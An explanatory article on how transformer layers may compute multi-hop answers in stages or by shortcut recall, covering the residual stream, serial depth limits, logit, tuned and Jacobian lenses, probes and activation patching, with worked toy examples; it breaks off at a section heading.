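# Staged computation and shortcut recall across the layers of a transformer

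## What a transformer layer does, and what counts as a stage

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a text and scores every word or word fragment that could come next. To do this, it passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which works on what the layers below it have produced. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. According to *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, modern frontier models probably have around 100.

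A transformer always runs its layers in order, but it may not compute an answer in ordered steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A person would reach the answer, 8, by first identifying the animal as a spider, which the prompt never names. A model may do the same through staged computation, in which some layers produce "spider" and later layers use it to produce "8". Or it may use a shortcut, which reaches the right answer without the intermediate result the question calls for. In this example, the shortcut would go directly from the words "legs" and "webs" to "8".

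### The residual stream

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Before the first layer, the vector holds little more than the token's identity.

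A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network). Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. At the position of "is", a head compares the current vector with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds up transformed copies of those vectors using the weights. It has no access to later positions. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation in which the first matrix holds pattern detectors and the second supplies a vector to add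 for each pattern found, so an MLP can work like a memory.

Let h_l be the residual stream at one position on entry to layer l, a_l the output of attention there, and m_l the output of the MLP. Then

h_(l+1) = h_l + a_l + m_l

In the usual design the MLP receives h_l + a_l, so it can use what attention has just added in the same layer. The equation leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before attention and again before the MLP. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Ferrando and colleagues show that, because the unembedding is linear, the score of a token such as "8" is the sum of contributions from the starting vector, every attention head and every MLP, if we treat the final rescaling as fixed.

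Information can persist across layers because each layer adds its output to the stream. Suppose that layer 10 adds a vector v that stands for "spider". No later layer has to copy v forward, because v remains a term in the sum. A much later layer can recover it by measuring how far the stream points in the direction of v, and this measurement stays the same as long as the layers in between add only vectors at right angles to v. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it says that the additive structure ensures that information survives. Elhage and colleagues note that information persists unless another layer deletes it, and they saw hints that some neurons and heads do this by writing the negative of what they read from the stream. The signals of different components also have to share directions, because a single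 MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) adds the formal proposition that the stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions. So if later layers use an intermediate result, it must be in the stream in some form before they use it, though a researcher may fail to recognise it.

### How many steps fit into one pass

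A forward pass is one trip through the stack of layers. Each layer uses the output of the layer below, at the same position or earlier ones, and no information flows from a later layer back to an earlier one. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) conclude from this in *Ceiling of a Task* that information travels at most L steps per pass in a model with L layers. A longer prompt adds parallel computation but no sequential steps.

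Counting layers is a coarse measure because each layer contains several operations that depend on one another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead count elementary operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, their upper bound on the longest chain of dependent operations is 11,322 + 20 · log2 T for a text of T tokens, or 11,662 at the maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the bound. The bound describes what the architecture allows, and doesn't measure how much of that depth the trained model uses.

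A chain of thought, meaning reasoning that the model writes out before its answer, lifts the limit. Each written token joins the input and a new pass starts from the bottom layer, so T tokens give T passes in sequence. If the model first writes "The animal is a spider", the next pass has "spider" in its input and needs only one fact. In a single-pass answer, which has no written reasoning before it, the model must find every fact it needs in one pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps a transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers had to multiply out a sequence of elements of a finite group, a task with one natural step per element. Models that wrote down the running product solved every length from 8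 to 128, but fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Models without a chain of thought failed once the sequence got too long, though deeper models could handle longer sequences than shallow ones.

These results do not settle the spider example, because two steps fit easily into dozens of layers and the theory mostly concerns inputs that grow without bound. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that one well-known bound applies only to astronomically long inputs.

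Some newer designs loosen the link between the number of layers and the number of steps. Looped transformers, reviewed in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), run the same layers several times within one pass. According to TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a design of this family, called recurrent depth. The change may be smaller than it sounds. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports, in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

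### Hops, stages and shortcuts

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, write a fact as a triple of a thing, a relation and another thing, for example (spider, number of legs, 8). Going from one thing to another through a relation is a hop. The web prompt chains two hops:

webs → (animal that spins them) → spider → (number of legs) → 8

The spider, the unstated intermediate answer, is the bridge entity. "The number of legs on a spider is" has one hop and no bridge. A model that can make each hop separately may still fail to chain them. Researchers call this shortfall the compositionality gap, and it is the subject of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026).

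A stage is a group of consecutive layers that performs one step of a computation. The examples below use a hypothetical model with 40 layers. The layer numbers are invented, and the routes are illustrations, not findings.

With the one-hop prompt, attention at "is" brings in information about "legs" and "spider" from earlier positions. An MLP there detects this pair and adds a vector that raises the score of "8". One lookup is enough because the model only has to recall a single fact.

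On the staged route through the web prompt, the model can't identify the animal at the position of "animal", because "spins webs" comes later and attention runs only backwards. It has to start at "webs". In layers 8 to 14, attention brings "animal" and "spins" to that position, and an MLP adds a vector for "spider". In layers 20 to 28, attention brings that vector and "number of legs" to the position of "is", and an MLP performs the same lookup as in the one-hop case. The steps must happen in this order. If "spider" appeared only at layer 30, the layers that look up the number of legs would already have run, and the pass could not go back to them.

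On the shortcut route, an MLP at "is" responds to "legs" together with "webs" and adds the vector for "8" directly, because the two words appear near "eight" in many texts about spiders. The network might even ignore "webs" and favour the number that most often follows "number of legs". Yang, Kassner and colleagues describe both possibilities in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* The model may have been trained on text containing both the first entity and the answer, or it may guess from frequency. Such a network would still answer 8 if a "spider" vector were removed from it.

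One network can contain both routes. Ferrando and colleagues expand a simplified transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs into four terms:

x·W_U + x·W_1·W_U + x·W_2·W_U + x·W_1·W_2·W_U

Here x is the input vector, W_1 and W_2 are what the two layers do to it, and W_U is the unembedding. Layer 2 works on layer 1's output only in the last term. In each of the two middle terms, one layer acts on the input and contributes directly to the scores. All four terms add into the same score, so a model's "8" may be partly staged and partly a shortcut. MLPs are non-linear, so the algebra is less simple when they are included, but they also add their outputs to a shared stream.

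Both routes give "8", so accuracy on this prompt cannot distinguish them, but they can differ on other questions. A model that works in stages could give the leg count for any animal it can identify from a description, even if that description never appeared near a leg count in its training text, whereas a shortcut covers only the pairings in that text. In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) name reliable generalisation as one reason to study this. Oversight is another reason. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a written chain of thought is a good target for monitoring because sufficiently long serial reasoning has to pass through it. Reasoning short enough for a single pass does not have to, so following it requires finding its intermediate results in the layers, and a shortcut produces none.

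### Four predictions

If a model answers the web prompt in stages, "spider" should be present in the stream. Researchers look for it with a lens or a probe, methods that translate activations into words or properties. Finding it doesn't show that the model uses it, because "webs" may activate "spider" by association without any later layer using the result. *Verbalizable Representations* gives a clear example of a word that is present but not always used. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on Spanish passages, "Spanish" was decodable from its layers whether its task was to name the language or to continue the text. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the network, the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Failing to find a concept is also weak evidence that it is absent, since the method may be unable to detect the form in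 which the model holds it.

"Spider" should also be available in a lower layer than an answer that depends on it. But the two can appear in this order even when the answer doesn't depend on "spider". For example, one lookup may lead from "webs" to "spider" at layer 10, and an unrelated one from "webs" and "legs" to "8" at layer 25. The reverse order is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues examined four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, answered correctly. On average, the final answer became decodable at the last token at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity became decodable at the subject token at layer 5.6. They found no such reversal on two-hop questions. The four-hop result counts against a strict hop-by-hop sequence, but the early answer may have been a guess that slower, staged work in later layers then supported.

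Changing the intermediate result should change the answer to match. If "ant" replaces "spider", the model should answer 6, as Sonnet 4.5 did. The answer has to match because almost any damage to a network can produce a wrong answer. Even a matching answer has other explanations. The vectors for "spider" and "ant" may carry traces of "8" and "6", so that the swap alters the answer directly. Animals also have few common leg counts, so a single match by chance would not be surprising. And a strong edit shows only that later layers can use a bridge entity when they receive one. In the unedited pass, a shortcut may have contributed most of the score.

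The last prediction is that the model should answer correctly when it has learned both facts but never seen them together. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Invented facts give firmer control over this. *Verbalizable Representations* did not change what its models knew, whereas *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they already knew, so a result for one set of facts does not hold for all others. A correct answer also does not show how the network reached it. Suppose training teaches a model that an invented person keeps a spider. The same training might link the person's name to much of what the model associates with spiders, including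 having eight legs. A question about how many legs that person's pet has would then need only one lookup, even though the name and the number had never appeared in the same text.

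## Reading what an intermediate layer holds

Every method for finding "spider" at an intermediate layer assumes something about how the layer stores its contents. If that assumption is wrong, a staged computation can look like a shortcut, or the reverse.

### The logit lens

The simplest method treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and called it the logit lens, after the "logits", the scores that a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The lens takes the residual stream h_l at one layer and position, rescales it as the model does after its last layer, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U:

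logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

The method converts one vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and it needs no training. Researchers usually sort the tokens by probability and read the list from the top. In the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the earliest layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right type, and later layers gave better guesses. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers gave the correct "oregressive".

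Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what the method ignores. The final state of the stream is

h_final = h_l + (the sum of everything that later layers add)

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' additions to zero. This causes little error near the top of the network, where few additions remain, and more error lower down.

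The lens also assumes that a direction in the stream means the same thing at every layer, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to match W_U. A network could rotate all its vectors at every layer without losing any information, and the logit lens would return nonsense. *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons why this is less likely. Layers add to the stream, so directions stay the same unless something changes them, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

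How well the logit lens works depends on the model. Belrose and colleagues found that it works reasonably well on GPT-2 but gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo 2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token. They also found that in Pythia 12B, the statistics of the residual stream differ more between layers that are farther apart.

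### When two layers use different coordinates

A change of coordinates can produce nonsense, which a researcher can recognize as an error, but it can also produce a sensible word that is wrong. Suppose a network with a two-dimensional residual stream has to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. France is the bridge entity and Paris is the answer. The unembedding reads (1,0) as Paris and (0,1) as France, but layer 10 represents France as (1,0) and Paris as (0,1).

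The network works in stages. By layer 10 it has identified the country. Between layers 10 and 20 it moves to the final coordinates by adding (−1,1), and between layers 20 and 30 it looks up the capital and adds (1,−1).

| Layer | State | What the state means there | Top word under the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1,0) | France | Paris |
| 20 | (0,1) | France | France |
| 30 | (1,0) | Paris | Paris |

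Under the logit lens, Paris appears at layer 10 and France only at layer 20. A researcher who recorded first appearances would conclude that the answer preceded the intermediate result, and might infer a shortcut. The correct order returns if the researcher first multiplies the layer-10 state by the matrix that swaps the axes:

S = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], so S · (1,0) = (0,1), which the unembedding reads as France

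A complete swap of two related concepts is unlikely in a stream with thousands of dimensions. A partial overlap can still mislead, since a modest false score for "Paris" may put it in the top ten. Researchers therefore want to estimate S for every layer of a real network, and the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are two ways to do this.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues learn the correction from data. For each layer they train a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l:

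tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l · h_l + b_l))

Training runs the model on ordinary text and adjusts A_l and b_l to minimize the KL divergence between the lens output at layer l and the model's final output. The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The model's own weights stay fixed. Like the logit lens, the trained lens converts a stream vector into a probability for every token.

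The trained lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth in the Pythia models, and a lens trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers. The researchers also checked whether the lens relies on directions that the model also uses. Ablating the directions with the most influence on the lens tended to change the model's own output a lot too.

The training target causes a problem for the study of stages. Suppose that every France state at layer 10 in the toy network's training text came from a question about the capital. The final output would always be Paris, so the best possible lens would map France to Paris. It would correctly predict the network's output but wrongly indicate that layer 10 holds Paris rather than France.

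In real models too, a curve of tuned-lens guesses can suggest that the model had its answer early when the lens itself predicted it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares lenses on a question whose answer is "red" and whose unstated intermediate step is Mars. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, while "Mars" appeared only lower in the list, if at all. According to the researchers, early layers already hold signals about the type of word to come, such as a colour, and the tuned lens has learned to report the most likely word of that type. In the first third of the network, nearly all of the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens came from the constant b_l, which is the same for every input, and almost none came from the trained matrix.

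The tuned lens's extra training does not always improve the readings. *LatentLens* (2026) tests the tuned lens on image patches that a language model receives as input. The tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points on one pairing of a vision model with a language model, and did worse on the other three pairings.

### Patchscopes and probes

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses the model itself as the decoder. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a prompt for this that consists of short repetitions: "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The researcher runs the model on the original text and saves the vector h_l from one position. Then the researcher runs the model on the repetition prompt, and at a chosen layer replaces the vector at "?" with the saved one. The pattern in the prompt leads the model to put the contents of that position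 into words:

description(h_l) = the model's output on the repetition prompt, with h_l in place of the vector at "?"

The output is free text, so it can name things that need several tokens, and the map from vector to words can be far more complex than a single matrix. But the inserted vector comes from a different context. Barez and colleagues warn that inserting it can push the model into states that never occur in normal use, where the model may lose or distort information.

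A second weakness, which matters more for studying stages, is that the layers above the insertion point keep computing. In one use of the method, a researcher inserts the vector for "United Kingdom" into a prompt about largest cities, and the model outputs "London". The vector may not have contained "London", because the remaining layers can retrieve it. If the same procedure on a layer-10 vector returns "8", the model may have computed the number of spider legs during decoding.

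Probes avoid the vocabulary altogether. A linear probe predicts a property y, such as whether a passage is about a spider, from the stream:

y = g(W · h_l + b)

Here g is softmax for classification and the identity for regression. The researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each with the correct value of the property, trains W and b on part of the data, and measures accuracy on the rest. Each layer gets its own probe, so the method still works when coordinates change between layers. The property doesn't need a single-token name, but a probe can find only properties the researcher has thought to label.

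A probe may be accurate because the layer holds the property, or because it holds something that accompanies the property in the data. For example, a probe for the answer "8" could score well at layer 1 by detecting the word "webs", if "webs" goes with eight legs in every training question. The probe itself would then be performing the shortcut from "webs" to "8". More complex probes make this problem worse because they can compute a property that the layer has not computed.

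One check is a control task, which involves training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. Barez and colleagues define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe that reaches 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, so most of its success may come from its capacity to memorise. Another check is to probe a network with random weights. Even a selective probe shows only that a property is decodable, and later layers may not use it.

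### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic's researchers published in July 2026, corrects for differences in coordinates between layers without training anything to match the model's answer. It uses a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the final state would change if the stream at layer l changed slightly. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final state per unit of change in the j-th number at layer l.

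*Verbalizable Representations* sets out the procedure. The researchers run the model on a text and compute the Jacobian from the stream at position t to the final stream at position t and at every later position t'. They average over positions, repeat this for 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, and average again:

J_l = E[∂h_final,t' / ∂h_l,t], for t' ≥ t

This gives one matrix per layer, which then stays fixed. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and continue as with the logit lens:

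J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l · h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

In the toy network, suppose that 90% of ordinary texts that mention France never ask for its capital. In those texts, a little more of the France state at layer 10 leads to a little more France at the end, so the Jacobian sends (1,0) to (0,1). In the other 10% it leads to more Paris, and the Jacobian sends (1,0) to (1,0). The average is

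J_10 · (1,0) = 0.9 · (0,1) + 0.1 · (1,0) = (0.1, 0.9)

France scores 0.9 and Paris 0.1, so the reading is correct. This is because the J-lens averages over texts that don't all ask for the capital. If they all had, it would have made the same mistake as the tuned lens.

This mix of texts does not fully separate the two methods, because a tuned lens trained on it would also read (1,0) as France. The methods differ when the stream holds another clue, for example that the next word will be a city. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, so it learns to use any clue that helps, including clues that merely accompany the answer. A clue affects the J-lens reading only to the extent that strengthening it would change the output. The J-lens also measures only the effects of tiny changes, which mostly leave the pattern detectors in later layers unchanged, so a tiny increase in "France"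 is less likely to trigger a new lookup.

The J-lens also counts effects on later positions. At "webs" in the prompt about the legs of the animal that spins webs, "spider" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear soon afterwards, so a method that scores only the next token may rank it low. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) supports looking further ahead by citing earlier evidence that a single vector already carries information about tokens several positions later.

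The Anthropic researchers tested the three lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known intermediate that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these intermediates best on all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. The J-lens's lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and larger on tasks such as arithmetic and rhyme. Even a J-lens built from 10 texts did better than the other two lenses.

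It remains an approximation. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that its reading amounts to a biased average over outputs that the model may produce later. A word at the top of the list is one that the vector tends to make the model output at some point, which is close to what the layer holds but not identical. Researchers have tried to improve the estimate. Yan and colleagues propose a correction, and the J++-lens, described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, keeps one matrix per layer but estimates it differently.

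The method also gives each token its own direction in the stream, the J-lens vector, which is that token's row in the matrix W_U · J_l. Swaps such as "ant" for "spider" exchange the amounts of two of these vectors. There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of J-lens vectors can make up any state. The Anthropic researchers therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of states that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, in non-negative amounts. The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the stream, and the lens does not put the rest into words. Barez and colleagues instead use "J-space" for a range of layers.

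### Which layers the Jacobian lens can read

In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readings make sense from about 38% to about 92% of the way through the network. Earlier readings are mostly noise, and later ones show the word the model is about to output.

Several measurements in *Verbalizable Representations* place the lower edge at about the same depth. From that depth on, a few tokens stand out from the rest of the vocabulary, and the top token tends to persist from one position to the next, as one would expect of a topic or an intermediate result. At the upper edge, agreement with the model's next token rises sharply.

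All of these measurements use the lens, so the lower edge might only mark where the lens starts to work. The average Jacobian has to span the whole network when it starts from an early layer, and may miss what is there. The researchers ran a test that did not depend on the lens. In 40 sentences and for 16 pairs of countries, they replaced the input vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors in varying proportions. In early layers the stream varied smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the model's depth onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This suggests that something in the model does change at that depth, but it doesn't show that earlier layers hold no intermediate results. The researchers leave that question open.

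The band also differs between models. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the method for Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma models, used a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, "France" was the top token by layer 6 of about 28, well below the 38% mark, so anyone applying the Sonnet band to this model would have missed it.

### Objections and replications

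The J-lens can only identify concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary. On a question about photosynthesis, its closest reading was the fragment "phot". This matters for any claim that an intermediate result is absent, since a model may compute a bridge entity with a long name that barely shows up in the readings. To address this, the Anthropic researchers built a template lens that covers about 12,700 words. For each word, they average the residual stream over passages that stop just before the word would appear, then extract what distinguishes that average from those of the other words. On 126 multi-hop prompts, the J-lens got sharply worse as the name of the intermediate grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed about level. However, the template lens sometimes shows the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

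*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) searches J-lens readings from Qwen models for 15 English and 35 Chinese words related to falsity. Qwen models give readings in both languages, so a list in English alone would have missed part of the signal.

The lens may also list concepts that play no part in the computation. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence while instructed to think about something unrelated, such as citrus fruit. Reassuringly, the topic almost never appeared in the readings when the prompt didn't mention it. But it appeared almost as often when the prompt only mentioned it as when the prompt instructed the model to think about it. At some positions, the researchers could make no sense of the top tokens. A general rate of false positives is hard to establish because nobody has an independent record of what a layer holds. For now, the lens is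 more useful for suggesting what a model may be computing than for confirming it.

The J-lens also did worse than the logit lens in a replication on GPT-2, an older model. It gave the model's own next token a worse rank at all 11 layers compared on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium. Fitting the J-lens on more text did not help. These results are partly expected, because the logit lens is unusually good on GPT-2, and the J-lens was also the worst of the three methods at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5, where it was still the best at finding intermediates. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, which its definition ought to favour, and on GPT-2 medium it fell further behind at later positions. The replication did not test hidden intermediates, so it is not evidence against the main use of the lens, but it does show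 that correcting for coordinates does not improve readings in every model.

It also showed that scores based on rank can mislead. Each token has a constant that both lenses add to its score, and on GPT-2 this constant has a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so common tokens start with an advantage. When the experimenters kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix, the J-lens began to do better than the other lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top guesses on all 60 prompts came from nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Removing the constant did not change which lens was better, but the effect could still distort a comparison between a bridge entity and an answer. If "8" is a more common token than "spider", it may reach the top ten at a lower layer because of its frequency rather than the order of computation.

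Results on newer open models are more favourable. *JLence* tested two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 2 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and reproduced five of six main findings. It did not reproduce the finding that edits to the J-space disturb some tasks and spare others, because in these models the edits affected all of them. The J-lens's advantage over the logit lens depended on model size. In the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the logit lens predicted the model's own output at least as well as the J-lens did. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, the J-lens agreed with that output 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. On the Eiffel Tower question, the J-lens brought "Paris" into the top 100 between 12 and 26 layers earlier than the logit lens did.

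Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* website lets anyone apply the method to open models. It shows "spiders" as the top reading when a Qwen model answers the question about the animal that spins webs. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* offers ready-made lenses for models with up to 122 billion parameters, including a variant called the R-lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that the R-lens keeps the model's normal forward pass but changes the rules for tracing effects backwards through the model.

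### What "first decodable at layer 12" means

If a researcher reports that "spider" is first decodable at layer 12, they mean that layer 12 was the lowest layer at which the word passed a chosen cut-off, for a particular lens, position and set of prompts. The model may have identified the spider earlier, in coordinates the lens could not read, or later, if the lens was predicting what the model would go on to compute. The result also doesn't imply that any later layer used the word.

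Whether an intermediate layer is judged to hold an answer can depend on the rank cut-off. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looks for prompts on which the model Minerva-7B holds the correct answer without giving it, and counts an answer as present if it ranks in the top ten. The J-lens found 25 such prompts, while applying the unembedding directly found 21. In the four cases that only the J-lens found, the correct token ranked 8th or 9th under the J-lens and between 17th and 21st without it, so a cut-off of 25 would have removed the disagreement. In the Eiffel Tower test, "Paris" ranked between 11th and 61st at layers 8 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, so it counts as decodable there with a cut-off of 100 but not with a cut-off of 10.

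Searching more layers and positions makes a chance hit more likely. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a random ranking puts a given token in the top ten about once in 5,000 tries. A search over 25 layers and 20 positions makes 500 tries. If the rankings were random and independent, the search would find the token at least once about 9% of the time. Real rankings are neither random nor independent, and a common word would turn up more often.

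Position matters because the model may form a result at one position and use it at another. *interpreting GPT* describes running GPT-2 on a sentence that began "when people say plasma" and later repeated those words. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but at the position where it made that prediction, the logit lens showed the word only in the final few layers. At the first "plasma", the word remained comparatively easy to find throughout the layers. The late reading therefore marked when the model copied the word from an earlier position, where it was already available. A late reading of "spider" at "is" could likewise be a copy of a result that formed earlier at "webs".

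Layer numbers at two positions can still be compared in one respect, because a result can affect only higher layers. But this constrains the order of the computation only if the model takes the result from the "webs" position. Liu and colleagues found a reversed order on four-hop questions by reading two different tokens, so an earlier copy of the bridge at some third position would change that conclusion. Rank curves for both words, at every layer and position and under more than one lens, are a much better basis for judging order than the layers where each word first appears. If the order of "spider" and "8" reverses when the cut-off moves from 10 to 20, the readings do not establish an order.

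## Changing an intermediate layer to test what it does

A layer can hold a result that the rest of the network never uses, sometimes because it has no way to use it. For example, after the last layer has run, a probe could still read a vector for "spider" at the position of "webs", but that vector cannot affect the word that follows "is" because no attention remains to carry it there. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this pattern in vision transformers trained to count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions showing the objects, but changing the activations there had no effect on the output. In the middle layers, the same positions strongly influenced the output, although probes read the count from them poorly.

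In other cases, a result could reach the output, but no later layer responds to its direction. Researchers test whether the model uses a result by changing it and checking whether the answer changes.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The researcher starts with two similar prompts that have different answers, for example:

- "The number of legs on the animal that makes webs is" (8)
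- "The number of legs on the animal that makes honey is" (6)

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the first, the model processes the web prompt and the researcher saves the activations. In the second, the model processes the honey prompt and the researcher records the scores for comparison. In the third, the model processes the honey prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the residual stream at one layer and position with the vector saved from the web prompt, and the later layers run as usual. If the answer moves from 6 towards 8, the vector carried information that differs between the two prompts and that later layers use.

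The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. The answer to both prompts above is a number of legs, so patching between them cannot locate the parts of the network that recognise a question about legs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds the parts that detect the language.

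Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for copying original activations into the altered run, and "noising" for copying altered activations into the original run. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and noising tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the last lookup needs both "spider" and "number of legs", and the altered prompt changes both. Restoring "spider" alone would not bring back 8, so denoising would not reveal its role, but noising it would break the answer. Now suppose the model also has a shortcut from "webs" to 8, and either route is enough. Noising "spider" would then change nothing, because the shortcut would still give 8, so an unchanged answer after noising does not rule out staged computation.

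### The recovery score

Most patches move the answer only part of the way, so researchers need a scale. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which here is the score of "8" minus the score of "6", and normalise it:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_altered) / (LD_original − LD_altered)

Suppose that the logit difference is +4 in the original run, −2 in the altered run and +1 after patching. Then

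recovery = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original difference. In this example, the model gives 8 a higher logit than 6 once the score exceeds one third, so a researcher who only counted changed answers would treat scores of 0.34 and 1 as equal.

A patch can also get a partial recovery score by damaging the computation. If the damage left "8" and "6" with equal logits, the logit difference would be 0 and the recovery 0.33, even though the patch had restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately.

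Probabilities have a different weakness in that they can miss components that make the correct answer less likely, as Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. Two of its attention heads make the correct name less likely. In the altered run, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, which left almost no room for a head to lower it further. Measuring probability therefore missed one of the two heads, while the logit difference revealed both. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, use a version of the score that replaces negative values with zero, so it also hides patches that push the answer the wrong way.

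### Following information from one token to another

Repeating the patch at every layer and position gives a map of where the information is. The table uses invented numbers to show what the map might look like for a 40-layer model that answers in stages.

| Layer patched | Recovery at the changed word ("webs" or "honey") | Recovery at "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
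| 32 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

At layer 0, patching the changed word turns the honey prompt back into the web prompt. At layer 16, patching that word still restores the answer, because no information from it has yet reached the last position. By layer 32, the information has moved to the last position, "is", and only a patch there restores the answer. Curth and colleagues add that if patching a position between the two restored the answer, this would show that the information passes through that position.

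The map shows where the transfer to the last position happens, but not whether the model had already turned "webs" into "spider". It would look the same if the model used a shortcut and attention carried "webs" itself. To tell these apart, the researcher has to change the representation of "spider" without changing that of "webs", which replacing the whole vector cannot do.

A full map also takes a lot of computation, since every combination of layer and position needs its own run. Curth and colleagues aimed for 30 stories per setting. They kept only stories in which the altered word had changed the model's top answer, because otherwise there would be little or nothing to recover.

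### Causal tracing with noise

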